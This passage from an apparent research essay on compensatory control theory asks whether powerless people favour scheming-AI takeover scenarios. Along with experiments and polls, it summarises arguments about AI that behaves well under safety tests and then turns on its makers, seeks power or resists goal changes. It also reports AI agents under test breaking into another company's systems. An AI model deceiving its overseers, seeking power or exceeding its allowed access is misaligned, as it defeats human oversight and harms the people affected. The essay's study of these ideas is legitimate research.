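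In their fifth experiment, Stojanov and colleagues paired conspiracy theories that earlier participants had found equally believable and equally typical, but that differed in whether someone was seeking control. For example, they matched the claim that governments secretly manipulate the weather with the claim that Bigfoot is the result of a failed experiment. If people under control threat look for a controller, they should be drawn more to the claim about the weather, but they were not. However, the average rating was only about 2 out of 7, and a small shift in belief is difficult to detect when hardly anyone believes any of the theories.

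The sixth experiment resembled the enemy study in which students read either a reassuring or an alarming essay about the US government. Participants read about either the government's competent response to Hurricane Irma in 2017 or its failures after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. If people turn to conspiracy beliefs when they can't rely on their government, a control threat should have raised those beliefs among participants who read about Katrina. The averages differed slightly in that direction, but the pattern was not statistically significant among the 501 people analyzed.

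None of these experiments repeated the 2010 enemy studies. They measured belief in conspiracies, whereas three of the four enemy studies concerned a personal enemy or a terrorist group. A person might credit a rival with more influence without becoming readier to believe that governments control the weather, so a direct replication would be more informative. But there is reason to doubt that the enemy results would replicate. Stojanov and colleagues estimate that, if the true effect was of average size for psychology, the 2010 enemy paper had a statistical power of 0.18 and one of Whitson and Galinsky's experiments had a power of 0.17. By the same calculation, two studies by other researchers that found no effect of control threats on conspiracy belief had powers of 0.52 and 0.88.

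### Why the meta-analyses give different answers

Reviews that combine many studies disagree about how much a lack of control matters, partly because they combine different things.

Landau, Kay and Whitson averaged the results of studies of various preferences for structure, and Hoogeveen and colleagues give that average as r = .24. Landau and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results more readily than null ones, but van Elk and Lodder found strong signs of it when they repeated the analysis. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, the original calculation overstated the standard errors (the imprecision of each study's estimate), possibly because of a coding error.

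The mistake matters because the usual test for publication bias compares precise studies with imprecise ones. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If the small studies with disappointing results are missing, those that remain will show larger effects than the big studies. With the wrong standard errors, this gap is harder to see. In Van Elk and Lodder's reanalysis, the corrected estimate was smaller, at r = .186 or about 0.38 standard deviations, but still clearly above zero.

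Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, combined published and unpublished experiments on conspiracy belief alone and found no significant effect (d = −0.05). In a later paper with Bering, they give the figure as 0.07, which is also close to zero. Neither the type of control threat nor the kind of people who took part made a difference. An effect was more likely to appear when researchers asked about specific conspiracy theories rather than general claims about secret plots. Losing control might therefore still affect belief in an AI adversary, which is a fairly specific story.

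Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to Believe*, combined 279 studies with more than 137,000 participants to find out which motives go with conspiracy belief. What they call existential motives, which concern the need to feel secure, had an average association of r = .16. This category includes low personal control, but also anxiety, distrust of society and the belief that the world is dangerous. For low personal control, the association was only r = .04 and not significant. When they analysed personal control separately from the other motives, it was r = .06 and significant, but still very small.

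| Analysis | What it combined | Result | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau, Kay and Whitson | Control threats and preference for structure | r = .24 | 0.49 |
| Van Elk and Lodder | The same research, corrected for publication bias | r = .186 | 0.38 |
| Stojanov and Halberstadt | Control threats and conspiracy belief | d = −0.05, not significant | −0.05 |
| Biddlestone and colleagues | All existential motives and conspiracy belief | r = .16 | 0.32 |
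| Biddlestone and colleagues | Low personal control and conspiracy belief | r = .04, not significant | 0.08 |

These results can all be accurate. Threatening people's sense of control may make them like clear rules or tidy categories a little more without making them believe in conspiracies. Insecure people may believe in more conspiracies even if briefly making someone feel insecure in an experiment doesn't produce such beliefs. Consistent with this, Biddlestone and colleagues found that existential motives had much weaker effects in experiments than in surveys, though the effects did not disappear.

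The corrected average of r = .186 is harder to square with van Elk and Lodder's seven null results. The correction uses the pattern of available studies to estimate how many are missing, so it can't remove every distortion. Researchers may also have measured several outcomes and reported only those that showed an effect. Earlier studies of belief in God had a pooled effect of 0.6, but Hoogeveen and colleagues then found no effect in a much larger study. The real average for preferences for structure could likewise easily be lower than the corrected figure.

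Biddlestone and colleagues also distinguished personal control from control over society and politics. People who felt they had little influence over politics and society believed in conspiracies more, and this association was significantly stronger than the one for personal control. For AI, this suggests that feeling unable to influence technology companies or governments may matter more than feeling unable to run one's own life. But people who feel shut out of politics may also distrust those in charge, sometimes for good reason, so their suspicion need not come from a wish for order.

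### Tornado victims and referendum losers

In *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022) studied people who had been through events outside their control, because a memory task is a poor substitute for actually losing control.

The first was a dispute over the name of Macedonia. In September 2018 the government held a referendum on an agreement to rename the country North Macedonia. Opponents organised a boycott, believing that the change could not go ahead unless half the electorate voted. Only 37 per cent did, and the opponents celebrated, but the country changed its name anyway the following February. Stojanov and colleagues had answers from 116 people surveyed just after the vote and again a year later. The opponents' average score for conspiracy belief rose from 5.19 to 5.48 out of 7, while the supporters' score hardly changed (4.62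 to 4.56). The difference between the two trends was of borderline statistical significance.

The researchers did not measure how much control anyone felt, so they had to assume that the opponents felt less of it. The opponents also had another reason to become more suspicious. They had seen the government go ahead with a change they thought they had defeated, and they could reasonably trust official accounts less afterwards. Conspiracy theories about the new name may also have spread among opponents during the year, whether or not they felt powerless.

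The second study took place after more than 500 tornadoes struck the American Midwest in May 2019. On 1 June, Stojanov and colleagues asked 266 people in nine states how badly the tornadoes had affected them, how much control they felt over their lives and which conspiracy theories they believed. People who felt less in control believed more strongly in weather conspiracies, such as the claim that the trails behind planes show that someone is changing the weather (r = −.33). The association was weaker for conspiracy theories unrelated to the weather (r = −.15).

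Three months later, the researchers reached 61 per cent of the participants again. On average these people felt more in control than before, and those whose sense of control had risen the most had also lost more of their belief in weather conspiracies. But the group's average for this belief fell only slightly, from 2.06 to 1.96 out of 7, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The tornado study by Stojanov and colleagues can't show that losing control caused belief in weather conspiracies. They write that tornado victims became more likely to hold such beliefs, but they first questioned people after the tornadoes, so they had no earlier answers to compare. They also couldn't assign people at random to be hit by a tornado. Those whose homes were damaged were probably also more frightened and under more stress, and had more reason to read about the weather, any of which could have affected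 their beliefs. If stress eased over the summer, people might have felt more in control and lost interest in weather conspiracies at the same time, without either change causing the other.

If the pattern is real, though, it counts against Landau, Kay and Whitson's claim that people will accept order unrelated to what they lost control over. Stojanov and colleagues suggest that people look for order in the same area of life where they lost control. If so, being replaced by software at work might give someone a reason to believe in a scheming AI, but feeling helpless after a flood would give them no particular reason to.

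### How defenders of the theory can reply

The most common reply is that the control threats were too weak. Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, suggest that recalling an event at a computer is too mild to bring back the feeling of living through it. In their paper on the tornadoes, Stojanov and colleagues add that participants may guess what the researcher wants, or quickly cheer themselves up by remembering something they did control. Even asking participants how much control they feel might restore it.

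Some evidence counts against this reply. In the first online experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the control threat lowered people's sense of control but did not increase their belief in conspiracies. In another, Stojanov and colleagues removed the question about control in case answering it was undoing the effect, but they still found none. The reply would also weaken the support for the theory, since many of the supporting studies used the same kind of memory task. If that task is too weak to lower people's sense of control, those studies' positive results need another explanation, such as chance or selective publication.

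Another reply is that Hoogeveen and colleagues asked participants to recall positive events, and lacking control over a pleasant event may not make people want more order. *Lacking Control*, a report of two experiments on illusory patterns, provides some evidence for this. Participants who lacked control in negative circumstances were more likely to see patterns that were not there, while those who lacked control in positive circumstances saw far fewer images than people with full control.

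But Kay and colleagues also asked for positive events in 2008, and found the effect. If the effect only appears with unpleasant memories, it is much harder to tell whether people are responding to a loss of control or to something upsetting. The online experiments on conspiracy beliefs did not ask for positive events, so this reply does not explain why they found no effect.

Culture might also matter. Many Dutch people are not religious, and the Netherlands has a strong welfare state, so a Dutch person who feels powerless may rely on the government or on science instead of God. Hoogeveen and colleagues therefore expected a stronger effect in the United States, but the American data gave stronger evidence against an effect than the Dutch data did. Culture could still help explain why feeling little control was associated with belief in God among Americans but not among the Dutch.

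A more promising reply is that only a lasting lack of control changes what people believe. This would explain why associations often appear in surveys when experiments show no effect. Van Elk and Lodder found that people's general sense of control was related to the outcomes in four of their seven experiments, even though the control threats had no effect. In the online experiments on conspiracy beliefs, people who felt less in control believed more in conspiracies, with correlations of about −.2.

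However, in Biddlestone and colleagues' much larger collection of studies, most of them surveys, the association between low personal control and conspiracy belief is only .04 to .06. The link may depend on which questionnaire researchers use, and even the larger correlations could have other causes. Stress, anxiety or low self-esteem might make people both feel less in control and be more inclined to believe in conspiracies. The beliefs might also lower people's sense of control. Stojanov and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas in which people who read conspiracy theories about vaccines felt more powerless than people who read arguments against them.

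## Would a scheming superintelligence restore anyone's sense of control?

Suppose that losing control does lead people to credit enemies with more influence, despite the failed replications. People would still have to see a scheming superintelligence as an enemy in the theory's sense. Whether they would depends on what the theory requires of an enemy and on how the writers who made the scenario well known describe such a system.

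### What makes an enemy reassuring

To restore a sense of control, an enemy has to replace scattered hazards, which Rothschild and colleagues call "indifferent and indeterminate forces", with a single source of danger. People must also believe that the enemy had both the ability and the malicious intent to cause the harm they blame it for, a condition Rothschild and colleagues take from the psychologist Peter Glick's argument about scapegoats. Glick objected to earlier psychologists' view that people mostly pick on weak groups, because blaming a group too weak to have done the damage leaves the damage unexplained.

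It also matters whether people can do anything about the enemy. Rothschild and colleagues suggest that people have more control against even the most powerful scapegoat than against chance, because they can direct their efforts against it. They offer this only as a possibility, and none of their experiments involved a culprit that participants expected to lose to.

The last condition is that people turn to enemies when their institutions seem unreliable. It comes from the third enemy experiment by Sullivan and colleagues, in which students who had read that things were running smoothly seemed to "defensively downplay" their enemies' influence.

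### What the system would be like

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, called the moment when a scheming system drops its good behaviour the "treacherous turn". He argued that passing safety tests is poor evidence of safety, because a system that was only biding its time would pass them too.

Bostrom also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. But nearly every goal would give a system reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and stop people from changing that goal.

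In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asked whether ordinary training methods could produce such a system. His schemer performs well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. He contrasts it with a model that seeks only the reward it gets during training, which might cheat but has no plan for after its release. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers used ordinary methods to train goal-directed models advanced enough to scheme.

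Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so can't choose the goals a system ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence with strange goals would kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the resources that keep them alive. They compare the contest to a chess game against a far stronger program, in which you can predict that you will lose but not which moves will beat you. They want governments to agree on an international halt before anyone builds such a system.

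### Why it might reassure people

Someone who follows the news may worry separately about cyberattacks, engineered viruses and propaganda. Bostrom lists six abilities that could help a superintelligence take power, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. A reader who accepts his account can see all three threats as possible tools of one agent with one purpose. According to Sullivan and colleagues, an enemy makes the world seem less random in this way.

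The system's motives are also easier to understand than its strange goals suggest. A prisoner who wants to escape may behave perfectly until the guards stop watching, and anyone can understand why without knowing where he plans to go. Carlsmith's schemer hides its goals for a similar reason.

The scenario also gives people something to do. They can try to align the system, meaning to give it goals compatible with ours, or try to prevent anyone from building it. Sullivan told Pacific Standard that people can meet their need for control through pursuits such as science, art and religion, which give them a small area of life they can master. Studying how to detect scheming gives a researcher such an area, but so does studying flood defences, which involves no enemy. The reassurance may therefore come from the work itself.

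The strongest support for this reading is the Al-Qaeda experiment, in which the enigmatic version of the group was the reassuring one. Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, so people could suspect it of almost anything. If mysterious power makes an enemy reassuring, it is hard to think of an enemy more reassuring than a superintelligence.

### Why it might not

Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligence lacks the malicious intent that Glick thought a scapegoat needs. It would be indifferent to human welfare, but it would still act for reasons, unlike a hurricane or the other random forces that an enemy is supposed to replace. It therefore fits the theory if people only need an enemy that acts on purpose, but fits it badly if they need one that wishes them harm.

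Anger raises a similar problem. Motro and Sullivan found that anxious people felt more in control when they were also angry at an enemy. It is hard to stay angry at a machine that has nothing against you. People who believe the scenario may find it easier to be angry with the companies building the machine, in which case the companies would be the enemy that makes them feel more in control.

The treacherous turn also undermines Ernest Becker's idea that enemies help because people can watch them. A shopkeeper's camera may catch a rival who breaks her windows, but would be no use against someone who behaved like a model customer for years and then burned the shop down.

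Friesen found that unstructured hierarchies put off people whose sense of control had been threatened, which suggests that a powerful agent whose next move they can't foresee may put them off too. But this evidence is modest, because the experiment had only 141 participants and the threat did not significantly increase their liking for ordinary hierarchies.

Finally, people expect to be able to fight an enemy, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win. People would have to oppose it before anyone builds it, and few have much influence over whether that happens. A nurse can sign a petition or join a campaign, and the campaign may give her some sense of control as a member of a group. But she can't align a model, and she may feel more helpless after reading their book.

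### What decides between the two readings

The answer depends largely on whether an enemy helps people by explaining their situation or by giving them something to act against. If an explanation is enough, a scheming superintelligence should be reassuring even if it is certain to win. If people need to be able to act, it should be reassuring only while they think they can stop it.

The Al-Qaeda experiment seems to favour explanation, because participants felt more in control without learning how to fight the group. But the United States was already fighting Al-Qaeda, and participants may have assumed that their government would deal with it. Nobody who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument could assume this about a superintelligence.

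The theory therefore gives more reason to expect that powerless people will believe in an AI adversary than that the belief will make them feel better. Researchers could test whether an explanation is enough to restore a sense of control by having some participants read that an AI takeover is preventable and others that it is inevitable. If an explanation is enough, both groups should feel equally in control afterwards. If people need to be able to act, the first group should feel more in control.

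The condition about institutions is harder to apply. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies and governments are failing to deal with the danger, so readers they persuade will probably trust those institutions less. A survey might find that people who distrust their government believe more strongly in an AI takeover. That would fit Sullivan's condition, but the argument could also have caused both the distrust and the belief.

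### Would another enemy do better?

People could blame the dangers of AI on an AI adversary, an AI company or its chief executive, a rival state, or a criminal who uses AI. The table compares how well each of these enemies meets the theory's conditions. The entries are judgements based on how people usually describe these enemies, and no experiment has measured them.

| Condition | Scheming superintelligence | AI company or executive | Rival state | Criminal using AI |
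|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives many dangers one source | Yes, up to human extinction | Yes, such as job loss, lost privacy and unsafe products | Partly, mainly war, spying and cyberattacks | No, there are too many criminals |
| Has motives people understand | Partly, since it seeks power for an unknown end | Yes, money and status | Yes, power and security | Yes, usually money |
| Wishes people harm | No | Rarely, more often careless | Often, in its opponents' eyes | Often, or does not care |
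| People can oppose it | Only before anyone builds it | Yes, through courts, laws and boycotts | Yes, through their own government | Yes, through the police |

The company meets every condition better than the superintelligence does, except that it can't account for as wide a range of dangers. It also resembles the oil companies that participants in Rothschild and colleagues' experiments were willing to blame for climate change. If people who lack control are looking for an enemy, we should expect them to often choose an executive they recognize from the news.

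A rival state suits people who trust their own government, because they can fear the enemy and rely on the government at the same time. Under Sullivan's condition, enemies and trusted institutions are alternatives, but the third experiment covered only personal enemies, and a government can't do much about those. Fear of a foreign enemy and trust in the government may well increase together.

If many people still prefer the superintelligence to the company as an enemy, the need for control can't be the whole reason. They may also prefer it because human extinction is more alarming than a company making unsafe products, or because they find the arguments of Bostrom, Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares convincing.

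### The same theory predicts hope

A frightening enemy is an odd source of order, and several experiments suggest that people turn to more cheerful beliefs instead. *Start making sense* (2012), Rutjens's doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, reports four studies on belief in progress that he had first published with two colleagues as *Yes we can* (2010). They argued that for people without religion, faith in progress can serve some of the same purpose as faith in God, because it assures them that things will eventually be under control.

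In the first study, students recalled a recent event that they had or had not controlled, then read a short essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. Those who had recalled an uncontrolled event gave the essay's author an average rating of 4.42 out of 9, compared with 5.63 from the others. The difference is almost one standard deviation, about two and a half times the average effect that van Elk and Lodder found after correcting for publication bias, but the study had only 36 participants.

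The second study, with 155 participants, checked whether losing control simply made people irritable. Participants listed three reasons why the future is controllable or uncontrollable. Half of them then read the essay against progress, and the other half read an equally critical essay about the Dutch railways. Those who had argued that the future is uncontrollable gave a lower rating to the author who attacked progress (4.06 compared with 5.01), but the railway critic got about the same rating from both groups (4.61 and 4.71), whereas general irritation would have lowered the ratings of both critics.

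The third study compared 25 students on a flight with 18 students on a Dutch campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more strongly in progress, but their religious beliefs were no different. Rutjens could not assign people at random to be on a plane, and students on their way to a holiday might be optimistic for other reasons. He also tested the reverse explanation, that belief in progress accounted for the difference in feelings of control, and the statistics were only slightly weaker.

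In the fourth study, 94 participants ranked research areas and policies. Those who had thought about lacking control gave higher priority to stem cell research, nanotechnology and hybrid cars. Then 43 of the 94 drew lines on a graph to show how much they expected technology and morality to improve. The lines for moral progress rose by an average of 7.55 millimetres by 2020 in the low-control group, compared with 0.67 in the other group.

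The low-control group's lines for long-term technological progress rose by an average of 17.8 millimetres, close to the maximum of about 18 given in the thesis. Individual lines varied too much for an average that close to the limit, so some participants must have started below the middle of the graph. This doesn't overturn the comparison between the groups, but it shows that the task did not go exactly as described.

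These results fit poorly with the hypothesis about AI. A book arguing that the most advanced technology will kill everyone resembles the essay against progress more than anything a believer in progress would welcome. If the effect is real and carries over to AI, people who feel powerless should judge Yudkowsky and Soares more harshly than other readers do.

People who feel they lack control might also put their hopes in a benevolent superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. A superintelligence that ran the world for our benefit would offer even more order, because it would have a plan, like the controlling God in Kay and colleagues' experiment. Compensatory control theory seems to predict this hope at least as naturally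 as it predicts fear.

### Hierarchy, trust and not wanting to know

Friesen's work on hierarchy suggests something similar. In one experiment, participants read a newspaper-style article about how little control people have over the economy, a similar one about how little control they have over their lives in general, or a neutral one about American farmers. Those who read about lacking control agreed more strongly with statements such as the claim that every company needs a boss in charge of everybody else. On a scale of 1 to 7, agreement averaged 5.05 after the economic article and 4.84 after the general one, compared with 4.66 after the farming article. People who welcome a boss when they feel powerless might also welcome a well-behaved AI system that made decisions for them.

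Noordewier and Rutjens found that losing control troubled people with a strong need for structure more than others. But in another of Friesen's experiments, with 85 participants, people with a strong need for structure liked hierarchy whether or not they had gone through a control threat, while people with a weak need liked it more after the threat. The difference between the groups was not quite significant. If it is real, a control threat might increase the appeal of an AI adversary most among people who do not usually care much about order.

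In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, Shepherd and Kay (2012) argued that people who find an issue too complicated feel dependent on the government, come to trust it more because distrusting something you depend on is uncomfortable, and then avoid information that might damage that trust.

In one experiment, 48 Canadian students read either a simple or a technical description of two obscure energy technologies. Those who read the technical one trusted the authorities more to manage the technologies (6.31 out of 9, compared with 5.39), though a harder problem usually justifies less confidence. In another study, 163 Americans read that the United States had either 40 or 240 years of oil left. People who found energy policy complicated were more eager to avoid learning about the shortage than people who found it simple, but only if they had read the 40-year figure.

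A study of 197 Americans during the recovery from the 2008 recession had a similar result. Participants read either a simple or a complicated account of how the economy works, then rated how much they wanted to read various articles about it. Among those the recession had affected most, people who had read the complicated account were less interested in articles with gloomy or vague titles than people who had read the simple one, but just as interested in articles with cheerful titles. Among those it had affected least, people who had read the complicated account were more interested in the gloomy articles.

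Shepherd and Kay's account suggests that many people would leave superintelligence to the authorities and avoid reading about scheming machines, because AI is complicated and people who accept the arguments about superintelligence think it is urgent. But they changed how well people understood an issue, not how much control people felt over their lives, so this is only indirect evidence about control. In their final study, of 58 Canadians, a complicated account of the economy did make readers feel more helpless. Those who read it ticked an average of 5.07 items on a list of 18 ways to get through the recession, such as growing vegetables or babysitting, while those who read a simple account ticked 7.23.

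Faith in progress may also make people less willing to act. *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014) reports four experiments in which people read that science is advancing rapidly and will let society control its problems. Reading this made them behave in less environmentally friendly ways. Someone who trusts that science will make AI safe may likewise see little reason to campaign about it.

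### Can one theory explain both fear and hope?

*Compensatory Control*, an early summary of the theory in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, attributes belief in conspiracies and the defence of political institutions to the same motive. These reactions are nearly opposite, since many conspiracy theories accuse those institutions. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* adds stereotyping, superstition and belief in intelligent design to these reactions. If someone whose sense of control is threatened could become more afraid of AI, more hopeful about it or more trusting of regulators, the theory would fit any of these outcomes.

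A defender could reply that the theory is about people's desire for order, not fear or hope, and that a scheming superintelligence and a benevolent one both provide order. Friesen makes the same point when he writes that "sometimes even negative order is preferred to positive disorder". On this view, the theory would be wrong if a control threat made people more inclined to believe in a future without any order.

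This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain enough to support the hypothesis about AI. It might explain why people prefer a story with a planner to one without, but not why they choose a frightening planner over a kind one. The only part of the theory that addresses this is Sullivan's condition about unreliable institutions, which rests mainly on one experiment. The other studies usually measured one kind of belief at a time. Rutjens asked about progress and found more faith in progress, while Sullivan and colleagues asked about enemies and found that people credited them with more influence. Neither result shows what people would have chosen if offered both.

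An experiment could separate these explanations by adding good futures to the comparison between a planned and an unplanned disaster. Participants would read one of four stories about AI. In the first, a scheming superintelligence carries out a plan to take over and kill most of humanity. In the second, just as many people die because thousands of AI systems interact in ways nobody intended. In the third, a benevolent superintelligence ends poverty and serious disease. In the fourth, a series of unconnected inventions does the same. Half the participants would go through a control threat before reading, and everyone would rate how likely their story was.

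If people who lack control want order, the threat to control should raise belief in both stories with a planner, but not in the other two. If the threat only makes people anxious, it should raise belief in both disasters, planned or not, and perhaps lower belief in the two good futures. If they want an enemy in particular, it should raise belief only in the scheming superintelligence. People may find a story with a planner more believable for other reasons, but those reasons would affect participants whether or not they had gone through the threat.

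The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose the threat raised belief in the stories with a planner by 0.38 standard deviations, van Elk and Lodder's corrected average, and did not change belief in the others. Researchers would need about 217 people in each of the eight groups, or roughly 1,700 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference for the disasters and for the good futures separately. If the real effect were half as large, they would need four times as many.

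## Do people favour AI adversary scenarios over other AI risks?

Whether people favour AI adversary scenarios over other AI risks depends partly on what "favour" means. Someone can think a scenario likely, worry about it, want governments to prioritise it, or just pay it a lot of attention. The experiments on enemies mainly measured what people think likely, while the common impression that people are fascinated by the idea of a scheming superintelligence is about attention.

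The answer may also differ between the public, AI researchers, and the much smaller number of people who work on catastrophic AI risk.

### What the public thought before July 2026

According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, people worry mainly about jobs, privacy and loss of control, and less often about catastrophe. One survey in the review found that 34 per cent of Americans thought highly capable AI might be harmful, including 12 per cent who feared catastrophic outcomes. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe conducted that survey in 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT.

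In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 66 per cent of American adults were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 56 per cent were extremely or very concerned about job losses. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, 70 per cent were this concerned about inaccurate information, but only 25 per cent about job losses.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, offers the most direct comparison. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, all run in the first half of 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers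 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the last experiment, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks well below immediate harms for both capability and likelihood. They rated the impact of both about the same, even though existential risks include the end of humanity. This may be because a ten-point scale leaves little room above a harm that people already consider serious.

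Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms, but none of these three questions measured how worried people were. The ten-year limit also lowers the rating of existential risks, because someone who expects AI to take over in 2050 should call it unlikely by 2034. The experiments do show that in 2024 people thought everyday AI harm was more probable, which is unsurprising because much of it had already happened.

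### Polls taken after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Surveys from before then may understate how seriously people now take the idea of an AI acting against its makers' wishes.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, about half of them very concerned and the rest somewhat concerned. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12 per cent of 2018. Zhang and Dafoe asked what people expected, while Quinnipiac asked whether a possibility concerned them, and people can be very concerned about something they don't expect to happen.

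Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In a poll of 2,051 people two weeks earlier, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use AI to harm others.

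These answers are evidence against the idea that the public's main fear is a scheming machine. They are much weaker evidence on whether people prefer a danger with an enemy to one without, because someone who uses AI as a weapon is also an enemy, with more familiar motives, and neither of Quinnipiac's options described harm that nobody intends. If people who lack control do look for an enemy, these results suggest that many would settle on a human one. A simpler explanation for the answers is that people have plenty of experience of other people misusing technology and very little of machines plotting against them.

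The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could call every aim important, so the similar figures may hide a preference. "Under human control" is also vague, since it could mean preventing a takeover or having an official check an algorithm's decision about someone's childcare benefit.

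The article quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose greatest concern was job losses, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said that people relate to it. He then said that he could do nothing to control where AI was going. Theusch seems to be the sort of person the hypothesis is about, since he feels powerless and has a machine enemy in mind, yet he most fears losing his job to a truck with no hostile intent. He is only one man, but his answer shows that someone can bring up an AI takeover without it being their main fear.

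Many other people share Theusch's expectation. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62 to 75 per cent. These respondents stated a belief about what will happen, which is a stronger claim than the one behind Quinnipiac's similar figure of 73 per cent.

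General attitudes to AI do not appear to have changed sharply after the attack. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The poll had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be chance. People may still have become more afraid of AI agents in particular, which neither question would detect.

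In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. This is the poll's one figure on attention, but the story was partly about the companies' own behaviour, and people have strong feelings about the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of those following the news may have been looking for a villain and seen an executive as one.

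Misinformation and fraud are harder to rank against loss of control, because a question about misuse in general does not separate them from other misuses such as terrorism. Pew's figures suggest that misinformation worries the public more than job losses do. If that is still true, and job losses worry people about as much as loss of control, then misinformation probably ranks above loss of control. But this inference combines two polls that asked different questions in different years.

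### What AI researchers think

In late 2023, the organisation AI Impacts received survey answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 per cent. This covers every route to such an outcome, including a war between states with AI weapons, so the median estimate for a scheming AI alone would presumably be lower.

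The same survey asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Among researchers, 86 per cent said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent said the same of worsening economic inequality. The list also included a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly, but this was not among the five scenarios that worried researchers most. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, and researchers may have changed their minds.

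*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey, which was emailed to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 replies. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents said how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. Those who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly. Those who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

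Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Only someone who holds a view like the second can take an AI adversary seriously, and many researchers seem to hold such a view. In the survey, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, while 37 per cent agreed that AI systems would be tools without goals.

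AI safety researchers and academics differed little on whether those drives would emerge, with average agreement of 3.71 and 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. They differed more on whether people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, where the averages were 1.29 and 2.93. The two groups seem to disagree less about whether an AI system might turn against people than about whether people could stop it. If an enemy reassures people only while they think they can stop it, few safety researchers should find an AI adversary reassuring.

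The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. Nine out of ten people he emailed did not reply, and those who did may have had stronger opinions than the rest. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety ideas. Learning the arguments might make people worried, or worried people might be more likely to look them up.

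Field's statements were about advanced AI and catastrophe, so agreeing with them doesn't mean that someone cares more about these risks than about bias or fraud. The AI Impacts survey did compare such risks, and the adversary scenario did not rank first.

### What people who work on catastrophic AI risk think

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that the adversary scenario gives people the wrong picture of catastrophic AI risk. The essay, one of the best known in the field, begins with the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone else. Christiano thought failure would probably look different, and described two ways it could happen.

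One scenario is gradual. Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure, and these are often not quite what people want. A police force can use it to reduce reported crime more easily than to prevent crime, and a company can use it to raise customers' stated satisfaction more easily than to improve their lives. As more of the economy runs on such systems, the measured numbers keep improving while people lose the ability to understand or change what is happening, without anyone having plotted it.

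Christiano's other scenario is closer to scheming. Training may favour systems that seek influence, because influence helps them perform well, and these systems will behave well as long as that is useful to them. He imagined a crisis, such as a war or a natural disaster, in which many automated systems fail together and people can't regain control. His account therefore includes an AI adversary as well as structural risk, but it drops the single mastermind, the part that would matter most to someone who wants one source for all their troubles.

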